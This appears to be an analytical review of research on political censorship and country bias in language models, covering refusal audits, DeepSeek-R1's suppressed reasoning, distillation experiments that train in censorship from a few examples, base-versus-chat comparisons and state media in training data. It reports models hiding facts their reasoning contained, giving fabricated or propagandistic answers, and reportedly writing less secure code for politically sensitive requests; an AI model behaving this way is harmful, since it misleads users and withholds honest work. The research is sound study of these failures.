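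They sorted the refusals by probable source. An error message or a stock text repeated word for word suggests a filter outside the model, while a refusal in varying words suggests fine-tuning. The wording is a useful but unreliable clue, because a model trained on one refusal sentence can repeat it exactly with no filter present. DeepSeek's models do this with a sentence about being an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses", even when researchers run the weights themselves.

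The Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian, and they refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. Both returned stock texts, which suggests a filter, but YandexGPT also generated many refusals itself. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, it replied that many sites had information on the topic and linked to a search page. Noels and colleagues suggest that the companies tailor their moderation to a domestic audience. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen showed a similar pattern, refusing more often about Chinese figures than about others, but their refusal rates were highest in Arabic, not Chinese.

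Google's Gemini shows how much a filter alone can affect refusals. With Google's default safety settings, it refused far more often than the other American models, mostly through error messages, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. It refused much less often with the optional filters off, but that test used a different version of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference. Some replies counted as refusals are also doubtful, including one that said Michael Collins is the name of two well-known people, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

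To find omissions, Noels and colleagues had another model check each description for praise or accusations related to international crimes, human rights or the UN's development goals. They counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such points.

However, the omission results for China are based on few cases, because the models reached the required agreement about crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born there. The threshold can also hide omissions, a problem the researchers don't mention. If all three Chinese models left out the same accusation and the other 11 included it, agreement would be 11 out of 14, or 79 percent, and the method would record no omission. The models with high omission rates also tended to give shorter answers, and the analysis doesn't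 correct for length.

### Chinese politics, and refusals that are not political

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked more pointed questions. They drew 145 questions on Chinese politics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put each question to nine models in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused at rates of about 60 percent (BaiChuan), 36 percent (DeepSeek), 32 percent (Baidu's Ernie Bot) and 10 percent (ChatGLM). The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

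The Chinese models differ less clearly from the American ones on accuracy. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example, that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers failed this test. BaiChuan and ChatGLM each failed it 8.3 percent of the time, which is within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent. BaiChuan therefore censors mostly by refusing to answer, while DeepSeek both refuses and gives inaccurate answers.

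Pan and Xu tested whether weaker models or different training text could explain the gap by asking 30 less sensitive questions from the same set. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models shrank. General weakness would have affected both kinds of question. Censored training text is harder to rule out, because it would have its largest effect on the sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu argue that it can't be the whole explanation, since switching from Chinese to English reduced refusals much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one.

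Pan and Xu also point out that ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation having an effect, but ChatGLM is only one model, and they say their study can't establish a cause. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the refusal rates are mostly of historical interest.

A model may also refuse a prompt on a political subject for reasons unrelated to politics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts were harmful requests in a Chinese setting, which any safety-tuned model would refuse. Anyone who tested only Chinese models on this set would badly overestimate how much they censor.

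One remedy is to keep the request and change the country. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, rewrote prompts of this kind for the United States, France, China, Russia, Italy and Israel. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5 refused the Chinese version and answered the French one, which a general safety rule wouldn't explain. In a second test, they reduced each prompt to its topics and asked whether the model could answer questions about them. They count a refusal here as censorship, and by that standard most of their seven models, American ones included, censor to some degree. This seems too generous a definition to me to settle much, 

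since a model may decline a topic because it is dangerous, or agree to discuss it and then give a slanted account.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its visible reasoning

Naseh and colleagues built a cleaner set of prompts for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took sensitive subjects from articles deleted from the Chinese internet and archived by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. They collected questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. They dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 prompts in English.

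R1 openly refused in 2.7 percent of its censored answers. In the other 97.3 percent, it skipped its reasoning and gave a formulaic statement praising China or its policies. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

Because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored, the set can't show how often R1 censors in general. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects, and about two thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine around 1960. Naseh and colleagues report that the censorship is present in the weights DeepSeek distributes for local use, so the company's server can't be the only cause.

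DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4 percent of the 10,030 prompts. The comparison is biased against R1 because the prompts were chosen for R1's failures. Still, the two closely related models differ a great deal, so one can't assume that "Chinese tuning" is uniform even within one company.

R1's written reasoning seems to offer a look behind the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used it to look for facts that R1 mentions while reasoning and then leaves out. They asked R1 in Mandarin, through DeepSeek's own API, to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. Twelve topics produced an error or a blank. For the rest, they computed a relevance score:

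relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning)

The score was zero for 72 topics, about 11 percent, meaning that R1 used words from the question in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China scored zero. The 72 topics were concentrated in law enforcement, politics and history, and mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

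Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, had V3 write an answer from it, and treated this as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers were less likely to contain words such as "transparency" and "oversight", and more likely to contain "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*. This part of the study is much weaker, because any two models differ in their everyday vocabulary and V3, which censors some of the same subjects, is a poor standard of candour.

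R1's reasoning may not show what the model believes, because it is more text from the same weights and training shapes it too. When Ko asked R1 about Taiwan, the reasoning included a statement that the answer must convey the One China principle. Across these three audits, R1 sometimes skips its reasoning, sometimes reasons on topic and then changes the subject, and sometimes argues for the official position from the start. Qiu and colleagues can't tell whether the change of subject comes from the training text, fine-tuning or a filter, because they only had access to the hosted service.

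### What distillation passes on

DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the 10,030 prompts, mostly questions about Tiananmen. If R1's censorship had affected everything it wrote, the smaller models should have learned it along with R1's skill in mathematics.

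The distilled models tested in *R1dacted* hardly censored at all, but later papers have misreported this result. Ko cites *R1dacted* as evidence that censorship transfers to the distilled models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their low refusal rate differs from Naseh's because Naseh tested distilled models with stricter moderation. The difference is more likely due to how the two teams chose their prompts and what they counted.

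Censorship does transfer easily when someone includes it in the training data. Naseh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 such answers, the new model gave censored answers to 82 percent of 200 unseen questions about Taiwan, and with 30 the rate rose to 95.5 percent. When they replaced the 10 answers with one fixed refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5 percent. Scores in mathematics and science barely changed.

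So a tiny share of the training data can teach a model to censor, and a new model can be trained on a great deal of R1's other output without picking up the censorship. Both results suggest that censorship is fairly separable from a model's general abilities. However, the transfer experiment used one small Chinese model that may already have had some political tuning, and a model without such tuning might need more examples to learn censorship.

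### The language of the prompt

Ko's benchmark has ten questions, each in Traditional Chinese and English. An answer passes if it acknowledges Taiwan's self-government and avoids a list of phrases associated with Beijing. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten questions in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 passed none in either. Ko counts 15 of the 17 models as inconsistent between languages, but the results table shows only 12. The other three, including Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1, got the same result in both languages on every question.

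DeepSeek Chat, a general-purpose model from the same company as R1, passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko takes this, along with one-point gaps in two other Chinese models, as a sign that developers tune their English answers to carry propaganda abroad. The evidence is too thin for that. A fourth Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did slightly better in English. For DeepSeek Chat, Ko reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.046), but the test relies on an approximation that works badly with so few questions. The two languages disagreed on four questions, all in the same direction. If each disagreement were a coin toss, the chance of all four falling the same way would be:

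2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

That isn't significant by the usual standard. The scoring is also strict, since a response fails if it contains "One China principle", even if it only describes Beijing's position. Ko, who did the scoring, is a politician with a stake in the answer.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, found the opposite pattern with a much larger set of questions. The team, from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, turned 1,200 news stories into general questions with no names or places, such as what the wider effects of corporate layoffs are. GPT-4o labeled 6.8 percent of R1's answers in Simplified Chinese as containing Chinese state propaganda, compared with a smaller share in Traditional Chinese and one answer (0.08 percent) in English.

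OpenAI's o3-mini-high showed nearly the same pattern, with 4.8 percent in Simplified Chinese and 0.17 percent in English. On these questions, the language mattered far more than the developer's country, whereas Pan and Xu found the reverse. The difference is probably due to the kind of question. Pan and Xu asked about subjects that Chinese companies have to control, where the developer's choices matter most. A general question about layoffs gives a developer little reason to intervene, so the answer depends more on the model's training data in that language. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, likewise found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

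The two models did differ in anti-American framing, which GPT-4o found in 5 percent of R1's answers in Simplified Chinese and in none of o3-mini-high's answers in any language. A single human annotator checked samples of these judgments and mostly agreed with them.

R1's censorship of direct questions persists across languages more than this milder slant does. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. A developer is unlikely to have written many political examples in Farsi, so the tuned model probably responds to the subject and not just to particular words. That would be deeper than a keyword list, though still limited to the subjects the developer cares about.

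### Effects outside political subjects

The audits contain a little evidence on how far the slant extends across topics. Huang and colleagues stress that R1's slant also appears in cultural and lifestyle topics, but o3-mini-high's does too. Among answers in Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o flagged propaganda in 7.4 percent of R1's answers on culture and 4.9 percent of o3-mini-high's. On tourism, the figure was 8.3 percent for both models. Most of this slant therefore can't come from Chinese post-training, unless OpenAI's model acquired it indirectly.

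The distillation experiment had a clearer side effect. As Naseh and colleagues added more censored answers about Taiwan, the new model also censored more questions on other Chinese subjects, and it began to answer biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first, though its answers weren't necessarily wrong. The model had apparently learned both the content of R1's censored replies and their form, which skips the reasoning. Narrow political tuning can evidently affect unrelated tasks, at least when the rest of the training set is as small as 1,000 examples.

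More worryingly, political tuning might make a model do worse work for some users. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request contained words that are politically sensitive in China. This would be a much broader effect than a slanted answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, because the coding task has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike sells protection against such weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. A convincing replication would run the open weights, compare the sensitive words with equally irrelevant neutral ones, and give the same requests to models from other countries. Even a solid result would not establish the cause, since the words might disrupt the model's reasoning as censored subjects do, without the model having any disposition to harm particular groups.

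### One answer, several possible causes

One of the Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested described Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have guessed because a filter had removed Liu from its training text. It may instead have learned the facts and then been tuned away from them, as in Qwen3-8B, which described Pearl Harbor instead when Frank suppressed its refusals to answer questions about Tiananmen. Or it may have made the kind of mistake that weak models make about many people.

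The two largest audits would classify this answer in opposite ways. Pan and Xu count a fabrication as a sign of censorship because it withholds correct information. Noels and colleagues exclude it as a hallucination, reasoning that a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up. Both rules are reasonable, and asking more questions of the same kind would not show which is right in a given case.

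Asking in another language sometimes reveals what a model has learned. Zhipu's GLM-Z1, for example, answered accurately in English, which showed that it had learned the facts. But a model that gives the approved account in every language may still have learned them. The same transcript could come from a model that learned only the approved account, a model that represents the events accurately but never expresses them, or a server that replaces accurate answers with approved ones.

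## Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions

A finished model's answers can't show whether a slant came from pretraining or from post-training. When a developer also publishes the base model, researchers can put the same questions to both versions and see which answers change. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven such pairs of open-weight models, from seven companies in the United States, France and China, and concludes that preferences between countries originate in post-training. One of the seven pairs supports this well, but the evidence that it holds generally is much weaker.

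### Measuring which country a model favours

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries, with blanks for the names. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the airspace of the second, which shoots it down and kills the crew. The first country claims a navigation error, and the second calls the incursion deliberate. The researchers filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries and asked, in English, French and Chinese, which country had acted more justifiably.

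A model had to answer A or B. The researchers read the probability it gave to each letter and took the difference of the logarithms:

score = log *P*(A) − log *P*(B)

If China is country A, a positive score favours China. A score of zero means even odds, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

Small models often favour one letter regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers ran every dispute with the countries in both orders. Suppose a model favours China by *c* and the letter B by *k*. China's score is *c* − *k* when China is A and *c* + *k* when it is B, so the average is *c*. Swapping the names also puts each country in both roles in the dispute.

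They also asked the opposite question, which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China on the first question and the other country on the second. If it chooses the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. Bladon and Bent kept the 31 disputes in which the answer reversed in at least 70 percent of the combinations of model and language. Lowering the threshold to 50 percent kept 75 disputes and did not change the direction of the results.

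### What changed between base and chat versions

The table gives the scores for China with English prompts. The last column shows the results when the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, on a scale from −1 (always against China) to +1 (always for China). The approximate figures for Meta and Google are calculated from the average shift that Bladon and Bent report.

| Developer and model | Base | Chat | Change | Side chosen after reasoning |
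|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | +0.03 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | −0.05 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | −0.12 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Meta, LLaMA 3 8B | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 | 0.00 |
| Google, Gemma 4 8B | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 | −0.42 |
| Mistral AI, Mistral 7B | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 | −0.50 |

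Qwen changed the most. Its base model gave China odds of about 0.86 to 1, not significantly different from even, and its chat model gave about 18 to 1, an increase by a factor of about 21. (The abstract describes this as an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's final odds.) Qwen's base model was also close to neutral in Chinese, where its score was only 0.13 higher than in English. If training on a lot of Chinese text were enough to make a model favor China, we would expect to see the effect with Chinese prompts.

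No other chat model clearly favours China. Baichuan's +0.17 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and GLM ended just below neutral. Yi moved away from China, but Bladon and Bent saw this only after they supplied the opening bracket with which its chat version often starts an answer, as in "(A)". Before that, a simple reading of the two letters had missed most of its answers and suggested a shift towards China.

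All seven base models, including the four Chinese ones, score below zero on China. Bladon and Bent describe six of them as "near-neutral", which is fair for Qwen but generous for Mistral, whose score of −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China.

### Whether the shift follows the developer's country

Bladon and Bent count a shift as expected if a Chinese model moves towards China or a Western one moves away from it. Six of the seven did. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be:

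2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125

That is not significant by the usual standard. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but that result depends on including GLM, whose base model behaves so oddly that Bladon and Bent exclude it from their claims about base models. Without GLM, p rises to about 0.07. Without Mistral, whose base model almost never answered A or B, it rises further, to about 0.17.

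Mistral is also a strange example of a model that follows its developer's country. With English prompts, the French company's chat model scored −1.46 on France, and it counts as a success only because it also disfavours China. With French prompts, its score on France rose to +0.45. Bladon and Bent describe this as the only case of a post-trained model favouring France, but in their own table six of the seven chat models scored above zero on France when prompted in French, and Gemma scored highest, at +0.57.

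Mistral's rise of 1.91 is still the largest, but it may partly reflect how the model answers. The letters A and B together had only 9 percent of the probability in English, compared with 60 percent in French, so the English score is based on a small fraction of the answers Mistral might have given. French prompts also raised its score on China by 1.13, so the effect doesn't look like a preference for France in particular.

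Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China. They also moved the base models that way, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). Qwen's score fell from +2.91 in English to +1.92 in Chinese.

*PowerBench* (2026), a larger test, found no link between a model's bias and its developer's country. It measured how 24 finished models respond to requests that would shift power from one party to another, and swapped the countries of the user and the target. The bias had the same sign in American and Chinese models for every type of request, although *PowerBench* had predicted that it would follow the developer's country. *PowerBench* tested a different behaviour and included no base models, so it doesn't contradict the Qwen result. But it makes the Qwen result look more like the effect of one company's choice than of Chinese post-training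 in general.

### When a neutral score means little

A base model may score near zero because it has no preference, or because multiple choice doesn't bring the preference out. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the base version of OLMo, an American model, answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, so its answers can't be used to infer its politics. In the same study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's probability of answering "yes" had a spread of 9 percentage points across questions before instruction tuning and 41 after. A base model that hardly distinguishes between questions will look moderate on almost any scale.

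Mistral's base model has this problem in the country test. It put only 0.04 percent of its probability on A and B combined, so we can learn almost nothing from its score. Qwen's base model put 99.8 percent on them, so it at least followed the format. But a model can reliably answer with a letter even when the content of the dispute has little influence on which letter it picks. Bladon and Bent concede that post-training may have made their test sensitive to a bias that was already present. They think Qwen's result points to a new preference, and I agree that it leans that way, but it isn't decisive.

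The test can also mislead about chat models. When Qwen's chat version explained its reasoning first, it chose each side about equally often. It tended to choose whichever country was in position B, writing that this country's action seemed more justified, whether it was China or Indonesia. Its probabilities at the moment of choosing still favoured China, but the preference had shrunk to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Bladon and Bent say that Qwen's bias doesn't depend on how it is measured. This is true of the bias's direction, but a user who read these answers would see no overall tilt towards China. With 60 answers per model, a small tilt could have gone unnoticed.

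### Base models that contain more than raw text

The comparison assumes that a published base model has had no post-training, but GLM's probably has had some. Its preferences among countries varied much more than those of the other base models, and post-training reduced that variation but increased it in the other models. Bladon and Bent suspect that the base weights Zhipu released had already been trained on instruction data, but they can't verify this.

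The boundary between base and post-trained models is blurred even when a developer hides nothing. Many companies end pretraining with mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller, more selective collection. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, treats mid-training as part of pretraining, so whatever a developer includes at that stage ends up in the "base" model. Ordinary web text may also contain chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out such output in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example.

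Researchers can also compare a post-trained model with the wrong base model. Two releases of Shanghai's InternLM2 look like base models, and *Coopshift* (2026) had to use the documentation to identify which one the developers had fine-tuned. The other had received additional pretraining.

If a base model's training included instruction data, comparing it with its post-trained version would usually understate the effect of post-training, because some of the change would already be in the base model. Instruction data is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen's large shift. It is a bigger problem for null results, since two versions of a model can look alike because the earlier one had already been trained on instruction data.

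### Left and right

On the ordinary left–right scale, post-training seems to move models from different countries in the same direction. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models 89 political statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. They used 30 versions of each prompt, including some that reversed the statement's politics, and let the models answer freely on almost all of them. For each side of politics, they subtracted the share of disagreeing answers from the share of agreeing ones, then combined the results:

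bias = (bias towards right-wing statements − bias towards left-wing statements) / 2

On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), base models scored around zero, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama (United States), Mistral (France) and Falcon (United Arab Emirates) all scored further left. The sample included no Chinese models, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese companies' tuning also moves models left.

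The base models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and post-training made them steadier. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored as moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond", while the chat version leaned left with both prompts. The tuned models share a fairly stable position, so here post-training made models from different places more alike, although the base models' uncertain scores make it hard to tell how different they were to begin with.

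A more intensive test found that a base model can already lean left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each. The base version of Olmo 3 had a statistically significant position on six of eight policy issues. Every later version leaned the same way on the issues, usually more strongly, so post-training mostly amplified an existing lean. Ceron and colleagues could follow only one model family through all its training stages, and they tested it only in English. Still, their result makes a base model's neutral score on a shorter test less convincing.

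### Humans, data and the stages of post-training

The contrast between "humans" and "data" in Bladon and Bent's title is misleading, because post-training uses data too. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of that data matters. The researchers fine-tuned base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on two public datasets and tracked the models' positions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. WildChat consists of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca is a synthetic set of tasks and answers.

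On immigration, training on WildChat made both the American and the Chinese model more neutral, and training on Alpaca made both more supportive. Most of the change came early. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Of these comparisons, this is the closest to a controlled experiment, because base models from two countries received the same post-training. The dataset determined the direction of the change, and the base model's country made little difference. However, the Chinese state does not censor the subjects tested. Slanted pretraining text, including state media, could matter more on subjects it does censor.

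Preference training, which came later, usually changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the paired answers in the training data, which tend to take the same position. When they created pairs in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training did change the model's values.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the opposite timing when it tested the published stages of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model. The model's preference for harmless options stayed flat through the first stage of fine-tuning and jumped at preference training. A reasoning version of Olmo went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring the preference. Its preference pairs ranked the quality of reasoning, while the other model's ranked the assistant's answers in conversation. So no single stage is responsible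 for a model's values, which depend on what the examples at each stage reward.

Bladon and Bent can't make this distinction for Qwen because Alibaba hasn't published the intermediate stages. They also can't tell whether Alibaba meant to produce a preference for China, since training a model to be helpful or cautious can have the side effect of changing which countries it favors.

### What a late origin shows

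Even if Qwen acquired its preference in post-training, some of the evidence suggests that the preference goes deeper than a thin layer of approved answers. The test left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the subjects on which Chinese censorship is strongest, yet Qwen favoured China in every type of dispute. Its average score was +3.10 on politically charged types, such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes, and +3.09 on the rest, such as airspace incursions and maritime quarrels like those over fishing.

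 It favoured China most against Japan and the United States (above +4.3) and least against Indonesia (+0.78).

The preference extended even to countries that Bladon and Bent invented. Qwen's chat model rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, though it can't have memorised an approved account of either. Telling the model to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score on the first question from +3.09 to +1.37, which lowers the odds from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. On the opposite question, the instruction removed only about a third of the bias. The evidence from activations is weaker. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a reference model to reproduce Qwen2.5's activations on ordinary prompts. By one measure, the remaining mismatch tended to be large on politically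 sensitive subjects, but that doesn't show whether post-training caused it.

Research reviewed in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that additional preference training reduced models' explicit social bias but not their implicit bias. A test that names the two parties to a dispute could miss this difference.

The most direct evidence on timing and depth comes from a subject far from politics. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave Olmo 3 7B 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They made each request 30 times directly and 30 times within everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They then computed:

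depth = (share of direct answers giving the favourite) × (share of reworded requests giving the same favourite)

They call a bias deep if the favourite makes up more than 65 percent of the direct answers and the depth is above 0.40, and shallow if only the first condition holds. During post-training, the share of requests with a shallow bias rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent, while the share with a deep bias rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent. Most of the biases that post-training added to this model therefore depended on the wording.

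Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove, because further fine-tuning reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But shallow biases were more common to begin with, and both kinds fell by about two fifths relative to their rates after the first stage of fine-tuning. Rewriting the prompt produced a somewhat larger relative difference, removing about 15 percent of the deep biases and 23 percent of the shallow ones.

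Fine-tuning also introduced some of the deep biases. Among the deepest biases in the fine-tuned model, the favourite answer matched the pretrained model's in 62 percent of cases. Fine-tuning had changed the favourite in the other 38 percent, and the new favourite was just as stable under rewording.

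## Studies of political slant in training data

A base model's leanings come from the text its developer trained it on, and some of that text is public. In *State media control influences large language models*, the *Nature* paper mentioned above, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues searched public training text for Chinese state media and then tested how such material affects a model. They argue that governments that control their press already influence language models, including American ones they cannot regulate, because developers collect so much training text from the open web. They draw on six studies and accept that each has other possible explanations, but say that state control of the media best explains all six.

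### State text on the Chinese-language web

The first study examined CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The researchers compared its roughly 189 million Chinese documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One consists of about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

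They counted two documents as a match if enough of their five-word sequences overlapped (a cosine similarity of at least 0.2). Two assistants checked a sample by hand. Among pairs just above the threshold, one saw signs of copying in 86 percent and the other in 95 percent.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. The matches are concentrated in political text. Among documents that mention China's leaders or political institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 percent matched, depending on the name or term. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. The researchers ran the same search with a similarly sized set of Chinese Wikipedia articles and found a twelfth as many matches.

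Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten most common sources included a fiction-reading site and a machinery manufacturer's website. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the state text, which suggests that official wording has spread across the Chinese internet well beyond its original outlets. A developer who blocked every state media site would therefore still train on most of this text. Filtering by wording might catch more of it, but it can't restore the critical articles that censors deleted.

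State media from countries other than China also end up in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, another large collection of web text. In several languages with little text online, state media make up a substantial share of the available text, up to 17.8 percent for Uyghur. This method identifies articles by outlet, so it would miss the copied passages that account for most of the Chinese matches in CulturaX.

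### Official phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues had to look for traces of it in their models. They selected the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state text from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 that were typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one:

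distance = character edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text

A phrase counted as memorised if its distance was below 0.4. Three OpenAI models and two Claude models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases.

Many of the state phrases are slogans, such as a sentence about Xi Jinping's thought that lists the "four consciousnesses" and the "four confidences". A model could learn these from thousands of different pages, so completing one doesn't show that the developer used any particular state article. The researchers therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, and report that the models had memorised some of those too. But a model that can recite official prose won't necessarily express official views when it answers questions.

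### Further pretraining on scripted news

To test whether state text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this separately with three sets of text:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
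- random Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding anything state-coordinated

The random pages show how far any Chinese text would shift the answers, and the unscripted articles show whether scripting adds to the effect of state-approved news about the same events.

The researchers then fine-tuned each version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama model fine-tuned the same way but without the extra pretraining, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each model's answer about half the time.

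All three sets made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80 percent of the comparisons. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 random pages. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted articles answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country".

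The effect also spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the Simplified Chinese training text, and weaker in Korean.

This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training text and observes the result, so it provides most of the causal evidence. It shows that a model can acquire a political slant from ordinary text prediction, and that the slant can persist through later, unrelated fine-tuning. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model. The scripted articles were among the last things Llama learned, and late examples tend to have more influence on the weights. They also made up all of the added text, whereas in a real corpus they would be mixed with other material. In the experiments on narrow fine-tuning described earlier, mixing in ordinary text weakened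 some of the effects considerably. The researchers also ran the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but both models are small by current standards.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state text has a similar effect on commercial models, their answers about Chinese politics should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, since a model draws most heavily on training text in the language of the prompt. The fourth study tested this by having nine research assistants compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English. The researchers translated the answers into the same language so the assistants couldn't tell which was which. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent on other questions, which is about what guessing would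 give.

A larger version used 828 questions about six countries, with language models as judges. On questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt won 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the larger gap, so this national difference doesn't appear to be limited to small models.

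Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but not consistently about Britain or the United States. This pattern counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that models are more polite about governments in Chinese. It doesn't rule out that people who write in Chinese sincerely hold different views from people who write in English.

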